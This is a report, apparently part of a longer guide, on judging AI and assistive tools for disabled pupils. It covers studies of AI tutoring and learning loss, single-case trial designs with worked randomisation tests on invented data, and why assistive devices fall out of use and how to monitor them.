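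Researchers were still receiving money in the autumn, though less predictably. Lieberman (2026) reported in *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* that the institute spent more than $170 million just before the money expired on 30 September, after the White House budget office had withheld funds for months. In *Trump's Ed. Dept. Is Still Disrupting Grants*, Lieberman (2026) found that the department was abruptly cancelling grants less often than before but was also making fewer new ones. Russell (2026) describes one new award in *UC Davis Sociologist Receives $1.69 Million Grant to Study Long-Term Outcomes*. It funds a study that will follow former special education pupils in Oregon and does not test AI tools. A separate federal disability research institute also funds work on disabled pupils, according to the National Rehabilitation Information Center's *NIDILRR-Funded Research Supporting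 Students with Disabilities Along Their Education Path* (2026).

The rules for future grants are also in dispute. *The Future of Education Research* (Sparks, 2026) reported in October that research groups feared proposed changes would weaken scientific integrity. On 2 December, Congress's audit office concluded that the administration had made its cuts to the institute without a clear rationale or concrete plans, according to *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (Lieberman, 2026). The department has reversed some of the layoffs and cancellations.

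Companies could pay for trials themselves, but Jones doubts they will do so unprompted. In Boston University's *BU Wheelock Professor Reflects on Serving as Commissioner of the National Center* (2026), he says that industry develops AI much faster and on a larger scale than publicly funded researchers can, and has no incentive of its own to produce evidence. Much of the current research comes from abroad. The experiments whose locations are given in the 2025 review took place in Italy, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia, Greece, Nigeria and Sweden.

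## Running a trial with one learner

Kieran's school can test whether a writing aid works for him by comparing his results with and without it, over enough sessions that a good day or an easy topic is unlikely to explain the difference. The team first has to agree on what "works" means, because an assistive tool can serve two different purposes.

### Access and instruction

A tool gives access when it lets a child do something that her disability would otherwise prevent. Aisha may keep her screen reader for good, so the team judges it by what she can do while using it. A tool gives instruction when it is meant to help the child learn to do something alone, so the team has to judge it by what she can do with the tool turned off.

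Kieran's writing aid gives him access to the task when he has to explain the causes of a famine in history, but in a spelling lesson it supplies the answers he is supposed to work out. Even in history, it does some of the work for him if it rewrites his paragraph and adds a cause he had not thought of.

*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) mentions a dyslexic student who questioned how far people still need to learn spelling when AI corrects their mistakes automatically. For Kieran, who is 11, better spelling would still help him pick the right word from a list of predictions and write when the aid isn't available. If he has made little progress by 17 despite years of good teaching, he might sensibly decide to spend the time on something else. His IEP should say, for each goal, whether he is to meet it with or without the aid.

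### How learning can fall while marks rise

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI tutors on nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail. In autumn 2023, about 50 classes at a school in Turkey had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems without laptops.

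The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on the language model GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Average mark in practice | Average mark in the exam |
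|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and made no detectable difference to exam marks. Pupils with GPT Base seem mostly to have copied its answers. When the researchers simply asked GPT Base for the answer, it was right only 51% of the time. Yet its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on pupils' marks on the matching exam problem, which makes sense if they had never followed the reasoning.

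Later experiments support this explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, 585 adults recruited online worked on fraction problems. Those who had GPT-5 for 11 problems and then lost it solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Among those who had GPT-5, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. They chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain some of that gap.

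Learning losses may take months to appear. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher and homework took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The loss was small in the first month, and in entrance exams it took about two years to reach its full size. Most of it fell on the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Pupils chose whether to use AI, and the losses are so large that other differences between users and non-users may explain some of them.

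*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on by hand on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests for college students, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25%, enough to take a student from 60% right to about 53%. The margin of error for that fall in odds is wide, from 2% to 44%.

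Fifth-graders' study time did not change detectably, perhaps because few of them could use AI on their own. Kieran is about their age, but his writing aid gives him access to AI in every lesson.

AI help can also improve learning, or at least not harm it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) randomly gave some undergraduates AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those students did better on tests without AI, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools, pupils with an AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors. But human tutors checked every message the AI drafted, and few schools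 could afford to do the same.

These studies provide little evidence about disabled learners. Bastani and colleagues' table of pupil characteristics does not include disability, and Strömberg and colleagues describe their pupils by characteristics such as gender, home area and family income. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who could not solve at least one of three easy fraction problems, which probably removed some people with a maths disability. Disabled pupils could lose more than others if they use AI for more of their work, or lose less if the AI removes a barrier that had kept them from practising at all. The school has to find out which is true of its own pupil.

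### Three single-case designs

A single-case design changes the conditions several times, so that ordinary progress is unlikely to explain the results. The What Works Clearinghouse handbook, version 5.0 (2022), requires at least three opportunities, at three different times, to see whether the tool makes a difference.

In a **withdrawal** design, the child works without the tool for several sessions, then with it, then without it, then with it again. This suits effects that disappear when the tool is removed, such as a change in words per minute. It doesn't suit decoding (turning printed letters into sounds), because a child who has learned to decode "light" can still do it without the tool.

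The Clearinghouse checks for this by comparing every score from the first period without the tool to every score from the second. If the later score is better in more than 85% of these pairs, the study can't get the top rating. A reading teacher would want that result, so she needs a different design.

An **alternating treatments** design switches between conditions from one session to the next. It also suits reversible effects, and the child never goes long without the tool. Its main weakness is carryover. If the aid suggests a spelling on Tuesday and Kieran remembers it on Wednesday, his work without the aid improves and the comparison underestimates the aid's effect.

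For lasting skills, a team can use a **multiple baseline** design, which starts the teaching at different times for different skills, settings or children. Suppose a reading app will teach Kieran the letter patterns "igh", "ph" and "tion". At every session, an adult tests him on ten words for each pattern with the app turned off. The app starts teaching "igh" after session 6, "ph" after session 11 and "tion" after session 16, and the trial ends after session 21. If his score for each pattern rises only once the app starts teaching it, the app is the likely cause, since growing older or having a better class teacher would probably have raised all three scores together. The design fails if learning one pattern helps him with the others.

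Alsamani and Alsamiri used a variant called a multiple-probe design to study AI-generated visual teaching with three dyslexic boys aged nine to 11. Researchers using this design test less often before the teaching starts, which spares children a lot of testing on things they haven't been taught.

The Clearinghouse sets these minimums:

| Design | Phases | Data points for the top rating | Data points for a rating "with reservations" |
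|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 4 | 6 in the first baseline, 5 in each later phase | 3 in each phase |
| Multiple baseline | 6, with 3 different starting times | 6 in each baseline, 5 in each teaching phase | 3 in each phase |
| Alternating treatments | None required | 5 in each condition | 4 in each condition |

A withdrawal trial therefore needs at least 21 sessions for the top rating, and an alternating trial needs ten. A phase with at least three identical scores also counts as long enough. In an alternating trial, the same condition may not occur more than twice in a row unless the researchers drew the whole order at random.

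Some special education researchers think such minimums do harm. CEC Division for Research (2021), the research branch of the Council for Exceptional Children, objected to an earlier version that required five data points in each of six phases. A school can treat the numbers as a guide because it isn't seeking a rating.

Other parts of the handbook are easy for a school to follow. The same adult should run both kinds of session, at the same time of day and in the same place. A second person should score at least a fifth of the sessions in each phase, and the two scorers should agree at least 80% of the time.

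*Effects of a ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Intervention on the Productive Writing Skills* (Hoff, Grünke and colleagues, 2026) shows why the conditions should differ only in the AI. Six German ninth-graders with learning disabilities wrote for five sessions without ChatGPT's feedback, five with it, five without and five with it again. They wrote more and better with the feedback. But in those sessions they also had structured tasks for planning and revising, while in the others they did a mindfulness exercise and then wrote without guidance, so the improvement could have come from the tasks. The study ended with a single session without AI, which is too little to show what the pupils had learned to do alone.

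### Twelve sessions in random order

Kieran's team wants to know whether word prediction helps him write in history. He will write for ten minutes in each of 12 sessions, six with prediction and six without. His teacher writes "on" on six cards and "off" on six, shuffles them and records the order before the trial starts. The number of possible orders is

12! ÷ (6! × 6!) = 924

Here are some invented results:

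| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | off | on | on | off | on | off | off | off | on | on | off | on |
| Words written | 60 | 84 | 97 | 52 | 101 | 71 | 66 | 96 | 90 | 120 | 75 | 108 |

Kieran wrote 600 words with prediction and 420 without, an average of 100 per session against 70. A randomisation test shows how easily luck could have produced this difference. If prediction made no difference, each session's word count would have been the same whatever order the cards came out in. The teacher can therefore keep the word counts in place and use free software to try all 924 orders and count how many give the "on" sessions a total of 600 or more. Only three do: the real order and two others that put session 8, his best without prediction, among the "on" sessions. The one-sided *p*-value, which counts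 only differences in favour of prediction, is 3 ÷ 924, or about 0.003.

If his six best sessions had all been "on" sessions, only one order would have given a total that high, and *p* would have been 1 ÷ 924, or about 0.001, the smallest value possible with 12 sessions split six and six. Heyvaert, Wendt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Randomization and Data-Analysis Items in Quality Standards for Single-Case Experimental Studies* that a trial needs at least 20 possible orders to have any chance of reaching the usual threshold of 0.05. Four sessions split two and two allow only six orders, so the lowest possible *p* is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17.

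The cards could also have come out with all six "off" sessions first, which would make it hard to tell the effect of prediction from ordinary progress. To prevent this, the teacher can group the sessions into six pairs and toss a coin to decide which session in each pair has prediction. This allows 64 orders, so the smallest possible *p* is about 0.016. She has to choose the method before she sees any results.

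A small *p*-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but Kieran knew when prediction was on and may have tried harder then. More words may not mean better history, so another teacher should mark the 12 pieces without knowing which ones he wrote with prediction on. One boy's results would not put the tool in any of CEC's evidence classes, but they are good evidence for his IEP.

### Unaided probes

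The history trial cannot show whether prediction affects Kieran's spelling. For that, his teacher needs unaided probes, short tests of a skill with the AI turned off. Each week, she draws 20 words at random from the 200 he is supposed to learn this year and dictates them while he writes with the aid off. In his spelling lessons, where prediction is on, she dictates another 20 from the same list. The scores might look like this:

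| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with prediction, out of 20 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct without prediction, out of 20 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Kieran's scores in lessons rose from 65% to 95%, but his unaided scores averaged nine in both the first four weeks and the last four. He has become better at using prediction, which is useful in history, but he hasn't learned to spell more of the words. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result among 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs. An AI tutor raised their homework scores but had no significant effect on their exam scores.

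The teacher shouldn't read much into one week's probe. If Kieran can spell 45% of the list, his score out of 20 will typically vary by about two words either way through luck alone. She should also check that the probe isn't so hard that he always scores near zero, or so easy that he has no room to improve. A rise in his probe scores wouldn't have proved that prediction was responsible, because she was also teaching him. A multiple baseline trial could separate the effect of prediction from the effect of her teaching.

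If his probe scores stay flat, that is a reason to change how he uses the aid in spelling lessons. The aid could wait until he has tried a word before offering suggestions, or give a hint instead, as GPT Tutor did. The teacher can then run the probes for another eight weeks.

For Nell, an unaided probe means turning off only the AI. She keeps her symbols, board and gestures because they are her means of access, and she never has to show that she can manage without them.

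### The child's view and the effort involved

Pupils can be wrong about how much a tool has taught them. Those who used GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Kieran's opinion of the aid therefore can't replace the probes, but it is still needed because the probes won't show that he hates dictating in front of his friends or is too tired after history to enjoy football.

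Someone who did not choose the tool should ask him after each session how hard it was and what annoyed him. After the 12 sessions, he could have three more in which he decides whether to turn prediction on. For Nell, the adult can offer pictures for "easy" and "hard", and sometimes ask "Was it hard?" instead of "Was it easy?", in case she says yes to everything.

The team should also record effort in ways that don't depend on anyone's opinion:

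- how many touches or keystrokes each finished message takes, including those for rejecting suggestions;
- how often the child gives up, which Liu and colleagues measured by letting people skip problems without penalty;
- how much help an adult gives, and what kind;
- whether the child slows down towards the end of a session.

The kind of help a learner needs matters because a tool can replace one difficulty with another. *Single-Case Analysis of AI's Role in Action Plan Development for College Students* (Devine, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) studied students with intellectual disabilities who used AI to plan how to reach their goals. At first they needed help with what to write. With the AI, they needed help with copying and pasting instead. Counting requests for help would not have shown this change. The students became more independent at copying and pasting over time.

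### A stopping rule written beforehand

Before the trial, Kieran's team might write this rule:

1. **Keep prediction in history** if he averages at least 15 more words per session with it, *p* is no more than 0.05, his marks for content are no lower and he wants to keep it.
2. **Change or stop prediction in spelling lessons** unless his last four probes average at least three words more than his first four.
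3. **Stop at once** if he asks to, if he becomes distressed, or if the aid makes an error that could have seriously harmed him.

If nothing had changed, Kieran's probe scores would improve by three words by chance only about 3% of the time. The other thresholds are matters of judgement, and he and his parents should help set them.

A team that has bought a tool and likes it can nearly always find a reason to run two more sessions. If it checks the results after every session and stops as soon as they look good, it is more likely to find a success by chance. Heyvaert and colleagues add that a randomisation test is valid only if the researchers drew the order before the trial began. This conflicts with the common practice of extending a phase until the scores are stable. One compromise is to wait for a steady baseline and then draw the order of the remaining sessions. Stopping early to protect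 the child is always acceptable, but the team then shouldn't analyse the results as if it had finished the trial.

### Never comparing a voice with silence

If a trial withdraws prediction from Kieran for ten minutes, he writes fewer words. But no result would justify a school taking away Nell's tablet to see how she managed without it, because she could not easily tell a joke, refuse her lunch or say that something hurt. A trial of a communication aid should compare it with the child's existing AAC, never with having no aid. The Clearinghouse's standards allow a child's usual support to serve as the comparison.

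Comparing the AI drafts with the learner's own symbols is also more informative than comparing them with no aid. Suppose Nell gets six messages across in a session with AI drafts, five with her symbols and none without either. A supplier who compared the drafts with no aid could credit them with six messages, but they added only one to what she could already do. If she also needed 42 touches with the drafts and 20 with her symbols, each message took an average of seven touches instead of four, and she might reasonably prefer her symbols.

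Nell's trial should begin only after the authorship tests show that she can reject a wrong draft. Alternating sessions suit her better than a withdrawal design because they never leave her a whole week without drafts, which she may have come to like. In the sessions without drafts, her tablet speaks exactly the symbols she selects, and her board stays within reach. Her partner uses the board to confirm what she meant, and the team counts only the messages her partner understood correctly. The trial excludes messages about pain, fear or refusal. The tablet offers no drafts for these, and the adults respond to them straight away.

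If Nell asks for the drafts during an "off" session, the team should give them to her. The team still counts that session as "off", because dropping it or moving it to the other group would undo the random draw. Bastani and colleagues did the same with five class sessions that didn't go to plan, some because the laptops arrived late. Counting the session this way may make the drafts look slightly less useful than they are, so the team should also note how often she asked for them.

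## Why assistive tools are abandoned and how to monitor use

A child can stop using a tool months after it helped in a trial, when the therapist has stopped visiting, the child has moved to another class or the supplier has redesigned the screen. The often cited figures that users abandon a third or even half of their assistive devices come from very different studies, few of which counted children or communication aids.

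### Where "a third" and "half" come from

The usual source for "a third" is *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993), a survey of 227 adults with various disabilities who had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They abandoned mobility aids more often than other kinds, and were most likely to abandon a device in its first year or after five years. The survey is more than 30 years old. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026), an article on aids for blind people, still gives about 29% as the overall rate, but describes the research behind it as limited and outdated.

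Riemer-Reiss and Wacker (1999), in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, interviewed 53 US students by telephone. The students had abandoned 51 devices, including 15 they had used for learning. The abandonment rate is 38% if the 134 devices in the study's count of device use include the abandoned ones. But the interviewers asked about used and abandoned devices separately, so the 134 were probably only those still in use. In that case the students had owned 185 devices and abandoned 28% of them. No student reported abandoning a hearing device, but Riemer-Reiss and Wacker suggest that people who could not hear well on the telephone may not have volunteered.

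Claims that about half of assistive tools are abandoned tend to concern augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), but these figures include more than abandonment. *Comparing and contrasting barriers in augmentative alternative communication use in nonspeaking autism* (Yau, Choo and colleagues, 2024) repeats an earlier estimate that 30–50% of users abandon or under-use their AAC. *Parents' Perceptions and Experiences with Their Children's Use of Augmentative/Alternative Communication* (Berenguer, Martínez and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of speech-language pathologists by Moorcroft and colleagues for the figure that only 39.35% of AAC systems were used for more than a year. The other 61% were not necessarily abandoned, since some users may have moved to a better system or had theirs for less than a year. The two decimal places also imply more precision than a survey of therapists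 can provide.

The highest commonly cited abandonment rate, 78%, is for hearing aids. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018), in *Assistive Technology Abandonment*, trace this figure to publications from 1996 and 1999, although Barak Ventura and colleagues call it contemporary.

According to Omnicuris, a medical education service, Swisa and colleagues (2026) studied 27 children and young adults with customised devices, mostly for daily living, sleep and mobility, and found that ten of them (37%) abandoned their devices. Because the sample is small, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be from about 22% to 56%. None of these studies counted the children who stopped using AAC while they still needed it.

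### Several rates from the same 40 devices

Suppose a school district lends 40 pupils one device each. A year later, 12 of the pupils have stopped using their devices, four of them because they no longer need one.

| What the district counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All devices out of use | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% |
| Devices out of use despite a need, as a share of those still needed | 8 ÷ 36 | 22% |
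| Devices out of use despite a need, as a share of all devices | 8 ÷ 40 | 20% |

All three calculations are correct, so a reader needs to know which one produced the figure. If pupils use six of the remaining 28 devices only when the therapist visits, the district could also report that 18 of the 40 devices (45%) were abandoned or under-used.

Definitions of abandonment also differ. Barak Ventura and colleagues count replacing a device with a different type as abandonment. Petrie and colleagues call this a "good" type of abandonment, giving the example of blind people who no longer need a separate gadget to identify colours because a phone app does the same job.

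For a school, the reason a device fell out of use matters more than the rate, because each reason calls for a different response.

| What happened | Example | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Nell pushes her tablet away | Is the problem the tablet, the task or the moment? |
| Outgrowing | Kieran's spelling improves and he turns prediction off | Does he want it back for longer work? |
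| Underuse | A tablet comes out only in speech therapy | Who could use it with the child for the rest of the day? |
| Removal by others | A new assistant keeps the tablet in a cupboard | Who can give it back now? |

Strictly, only rejection and removal can count as abandonment, and only if the child still needs the tool. A device can also fall out of use for several reasons at once. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (2026) describes ten adults, nine of whom had used a standing frame in hospital. None used one after going home. Some had recovered enough not to need one, but the frames were also too expensive and bulky for a home, and one person who still needed a frame could not get one. The records may look much the same for a pupil who has to return a school tablet for the summer and one who has outgrown it.

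### Why people stop

Phillips and Zhao linked abandonment to four factors: failure to consider the user's opinion when choosing the device, ease of obtaining it, poor performance, and changes in the user's needs or priorities. According to Petrie and colleagues, changes in needs or priorities had the strongest association with abandonment. One possible reason for the link with ease of obtaining a device is that people think less carefully about something they get without effort. If so, schools should be wary of AI features that arrive free in an update.

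Needs can change within a day as well as over years. Petrie and colleagues mention people with dyslexia who have more trouble spelling when they are tired or stressed. If only a visiting therapist can change the settings on Kieran's writing aid, it will not suit him on his bad afternoons.

Johnson, Inglebret and colleagues (2006) report the largest of these AAC surveys in *Perspectives of speech language pathologists regarding success versus abandonment of AAC*. They ran six focus groups, then sent out a 106-question survey, which 275 therapists specialising in AAC returned. The therapists most often linked abandonment to a failure to maintain or adjust the system, attitudes, a lack of training or support, and a poor fit. Waller describes a smaller study that also surveyed 43 AAC users. It identified everyday faults as well, such as devices that often broke down, voices that were hard to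 understand and volume controls that were awkward to adjust.

Yau and colleagues interviewed nine parents and carers, ten educators and 11 clinicians in Western Australia, most of whom supported autistic children with little or no speech. Nine of the educators ranked lack of knowledge about augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) among the three biggest barriers, as did four of the parents and carers and six of the clinicians. One educator with a class of 30 said the school needed a spare device, because the child takes the device along when leaving the room and the educator could practise on it only by taking it away at break.

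Adults also keep devices away from children. All three groups in Western Australia had seen this, usually because somebody was afraid of breaking an expensive tablet. One mother heard from her son's therapist that the school kept his tablet in a cupboard. A survey that asked only whether he used his device at school would have recorded him as a non-user without showing that the school had put it away.

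Families' early experiences with professionals can also affect whether they abandon a tool. Moorcroft and colleagues interviewed parents who had rejected AAC. *Process evaluation of a complex intervention in augmentative and alternative communication care* (Uthoff, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2025) reports that these interviews showed therapists and other outsiders can influence how parents feel about AAC. The title of the Moorcroft study quotes a complaint that the family was "just kind of handed it". Berenguer and colleagues reviewed 19 studies covering 297 parents in total and also found that poor support for families was an important factor in abandonment. One parent said a speech-generating device was "like a foreign language" until the family had training.

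Better training will not solve every problem. Hocking (1999) argued that efforts to reduce abandonment focused on users' skills and overlooked how people see themselves, including whether they think of themselves as disabled. A teenager may know how to use a device and still not want to be seen with it. In the Australian interviews, parents described relatives who made no attempt to talk to a child with a device. Some clinicians thought that parents expected more stigma than they would meet, but parents see far more of the child's daily life than clinicians do.

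### What training and follow-up achieved in Germany

Uthoff and colleagues studied a programme designed to keep people using AAC after delivery. It was open only to people insured by one health insurer. After an assessment at one of three AAC centres, participants received four training sessions, up to 20 therapy sessions and support from a case manager, who coordinated the people involved and helped with problems such as getting insurers to approve devices. The comparison group had other insurers and received only the assessment. Both groups included adults and children.

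Four months after the AAC system arrived, family members and professionals such as teachers rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The final analysis covered 127 AAC users in the programme and 91 in the comparison group.

| Statement about the new system | Programme | Comparison | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I make sure it is available whenever possible | 3.36 | 2.82 | <0.001 |
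| It is easy to use in daily interactions | 2.63 | 2.19 | <0.001 |
| The person has many opportunities to use it | 2.91 | 2.54 | 0.001 |
| The person can use it without help | 2.19 | 1.85 | 0.024 |
| Communication is usually more effective with it | 2.37 | 2.17 | 0.167 |
| The person seems to value it | 2.61 | 2.47 | 0.213 |
| The person had a say in choosing it | 1.81 | 1.78 | 0.878 |

Eight of the 24 statements in the study's full table showed a significant difference, all in favour of the programme. About one would be expected to do so by chance. The first three rows above would remain significant even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and all three concern how available the system was and how easily it fitted into the day. The evidence that users communicated better is much weaker. Training and follow-up therefore seem to help prevent the tablet from going unused, but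 they may not be enough to make it useful. Both groups also gave low ratings for how much say the user had in choosing the system, which is one of Phillips and Zhao's four factors.

The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the insurers may have had different kinds of customers. Adults who have attended many sessions may also give generous ratings. Nobody measured how much people used their systems, and four months is too short to show what happens after a year. The programme was also hard to run as planned. About 69% of users had all 20 therapy sessions and 13% had none. The programme lasted from three to 27 months instead of about eight. One teacher enjoyed the visits but said organising everything around them took time away from her other work.

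Participants wanted the case management to continue after therapy ended. A school can do something similar by making one person responsible for the tool after the specialist leaves and giving that person time for it.

### What AI may change

AI could remove some of the causes of abandonment. Staff can edit the pages on a symbol device, but Waller notes that this takes training and effort. Waller also asks why people should do all the work while the technology only stores and retrieves words. If an AI tool suggested "penguin" and "fish" before a zoo trip, and an adult approved them, Nell's vocabulary might stay up to date even in a busy week. A child who can choose from suggestions may also have fewer codes and page layouts to learn.

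Nobody knows yet whether these savings keep tools in use. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe claims about AI and abandonment as hypotheses and call for studies that follow users over time and analyse their usage logs.

AI could also give children new reasons to stop using their devices. If Nell's tablet says something silly in front of the class twice in a week, she may stop using it to avoid a third time. An AI feature that rearranges the screen to put likely words first can also slow her down. She finds GRANDMA quickly because it is always in the same place, and if it moved, she would have to search for it. The tablet should show its suggestions in a separate strip and leave her usual words where they are.

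Updates can also make a tool harder to use. Many of the autistic adults surveyed in *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* had stopped using tools because of faults in the tools, including updates that made them less accessible. One person found a tool too cumbersome and wrote that the updates "made it less user-friendly for my needs". If an update moves a button, a six-year-old can't explain the problem, so adults may think that she has lost a skill or become uncooperative.

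The school should record the date of every update and, where the supplier allows it, try the new version on a spare device before the child gets it. Security fixes usually need to be installed promptly, but large changes to the layout can wait for a holiday, when the family has time to help her learn them.

### Subscriptions and closures

For *Minor Resistance*, Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues (2025) spent eight months studying a Seattle charity that helps disabled people and their families, most of them on low incomes, to get assistive technology. A case manager there explained that many communication apps charge monthly fees and that her organisation would pay for neither the app nor the tablet. If a family misses a payment, a child could lose the app she uses to communicate, even though her needs have not changed. Many AI tools run on the supplier's computers, and each use costs the supplier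 money, so subscriptions are likely to be common.

A supplier can also end a product that people depend on. Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, an app that helped blind people find their way using sound, despite strong support from its users. Toyota invested nearly $300 million in a wearable navigation aid for blind people but cancelled it before release. Barak Ventura and colleagues describe both cases and argue that when large companies change direction like this, they also put pressure on smaller companies whose products might have been more useful.

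Moxie, a talking robot for young children, relied on AI running on its maker's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 the maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working, so parents suddenly had to explain to their children why a companion would no longer talk. The company later offered a way for owners to run the service themselves, but few families have the skills to do that.

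Before a child relies on an AI tool, the school can disconnect it from the internet for an hour to see what still works. The child should agree to this first and have her other means of communication within reach. Her symbols and a basic voice should still work offline. Staff should also keep a copy of her vocabulary in a format that another product can open, and a printed copy for her communication board. They should know who pays for the subscription and when it runs out.

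### Phone bans that catch a child's voice

Many schools restrict phones, but AAC apps often run on ordinary phones and tablets. In January 2026 the UK government announced guidance on phone use during the school day, which says that schools must not disadvantage disabled pupils. In *AAC and Use of Phones and Mobile Devices in School*, a statement for the charity Communication Matters, Moulam (2026) welcomes this and points out that the Equality Act requires schools to make reasonable adjustments. Moulam also says that nobody should ration, refuse or remove a child's AAC, and that time limits on its use make no sense because children should always have access to their voice.

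As a compromise, a school might allow a phone only in flight mode, but Moulam warns that communication software doesn't always work in that mode. An AI tool might still offer symbols but not drafts. The captions Tomasz reads and the descriptions Aisha gets from her phone could stop. Moulam recommends that each school agree a policy for each AAC user with the family and the relevant professional, including how the device will get software updates.

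The exemption should cover breaks, trips and the journey home as well as lessons. Supply teachers also need to know about it, because they are the most likely to confiscate a phone in good faith. Under the exemption, staff can still block games or messaging if they are worried about them, while leaving the communication app available, just as they can turn off sentence drafts without taking away Nell's symbols.

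### When a child refuses

Adults often treat a child's refusal to use a tool as a problem with the child, but they can also learn from it about the tool and how they use it. Eight of the nine carers in the Australian study named the child's willingness to use AAC as a barrier, compared with just over half of the educators and clinicians. One mother said her son could not concentrate on his device when he was sad or angry, which was when she most needed to know what was wrong. Urging him to try harder would not help at those times, but a card with three pictures might.

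Hsueh and colleagues argue that not using a tool can be a legitimate choice. Some families they worked with spoke little or no English, while most communication devices are designed for use in English. A child who talks with her grandmother through gestures and a few Spanish words has little reason to use an English-language tablet at dinner. Hsueh and colleagues also cite research in which families who seemed to have abandoned a device had chosen a mix of methods that suited them better.

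To find out what a child is refusing, the team can change one thing at a time. If Nell pushes the tablet away, an adult can offer it with sentence drafts turned off, then her board, then the tablet again with a different partner or activity. If she uses her symbols happily but rejects the drafts, the drafts are the problem. If she refuses everything when her teacher asks about the weekend, she may just not want to talk about it.

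If a child refuses to use a tool, adults should respect that on the day but not treat the refusal as permanent. She may have refused because nobody has shown her what the tool can do, and the German results suggest that support can help. The team can offer it again after more training or a change of settings, and she should be free to refuse again.

### Why heavy use is not proof of benefit

People may keep using a poor tool because they have no alternative. Hsueh and colleagues cite research in which people used even unusable technology because their circumstances forced them to. Petrie and colleagues observe that when nobody has abandoned a device, professionals often take this as evidence that they chose the right one.

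Children may also use a device mainly because adults tell them to. A clinician in the Australian study described autistic users who had learned a routine of pressing a button when told to. The device's log would show regular use, but the child would not be starting any conversations.

AI drafts can increase the use recorded in a log even when a learner is starting fewer messages herself. Suppose Nell's tablet speaks 20 messages a day in October, and she starts 14 of them without a prompt. In January it speaks 45 a day, because her teacher likes the new drafts and keeps asking her to choose one, but Nell starts only nine unprompted. Counting words would make the increase look even larger, because each drafted sentence is longer than her own messages.

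Low use can likewise be a good sign. Kieran may need dictation only for long essays, and Rosa may use her body outline twice a month, on the two days when something hurts. The team should judge a tool by whether it is available when the child wants it and does what the child wants.

### A monitoring schedule

Barak Ventura and colleagues suggest measuring continued use after 30, 90 and 365 days. The schedule below includes those dates and adds the points at which other studies suggest a tool is at risk of being abandoned. No study has tested the schedule as a whole.

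| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The week before the tool arrives | Records how the child already communicates or does the task |
| Every week for the first month | Checks that the tool is charged, within reach and set up correctly, and fixes faults |
| After 30, 90 and 365 days | Checks whether the child still uses it, for what and with whom; asks her about it; records the reason for any change |
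| Once a term | Makes spot checks for a week |
| After an update, a new class or teacher, an illness or a growth spurt | Compares use in the two weeks before and after |
| Every year after that | Asks whether the need has changed and whether something better exists |

Most of this monitoring can be done with counts, without recording what the child said. An adult can note whether the tool was within reach, who started the exchange, whether the child used another method instead, and whether the tool had a fault. The team also needs the dates of updates and the number of drafts the child accepted and rejected.

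Spot checks show what happens when no specialist is present. Petrie and colleagues developed an app that asks users of mobility aids a few questions at seven unpredictable times a day, and another that lets them report problems when they occur. In pilots, people found the questions quick and easy to answer, but some phones delayed the alerts to save power. Seven checks a day would be too many in a classroom, but three a day at random times would give 15 over a school week, and a kitchen timer is enough to prompt them. If Nell's tablet is out of reach at six of the 15 checks, she is probably without it for a large part of the day, even if her log looks good.

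The team should ask the child as well as watch her. Once a term, someone who did not choose the tool can offer Nell her tablet, her board and a picture for "something else", and see which she picks for a game, a story and telling her news. Kieran can say which features he would keep if he could have only two. Aisha could send a short voice note whenever a description fails, before she forgets the details.

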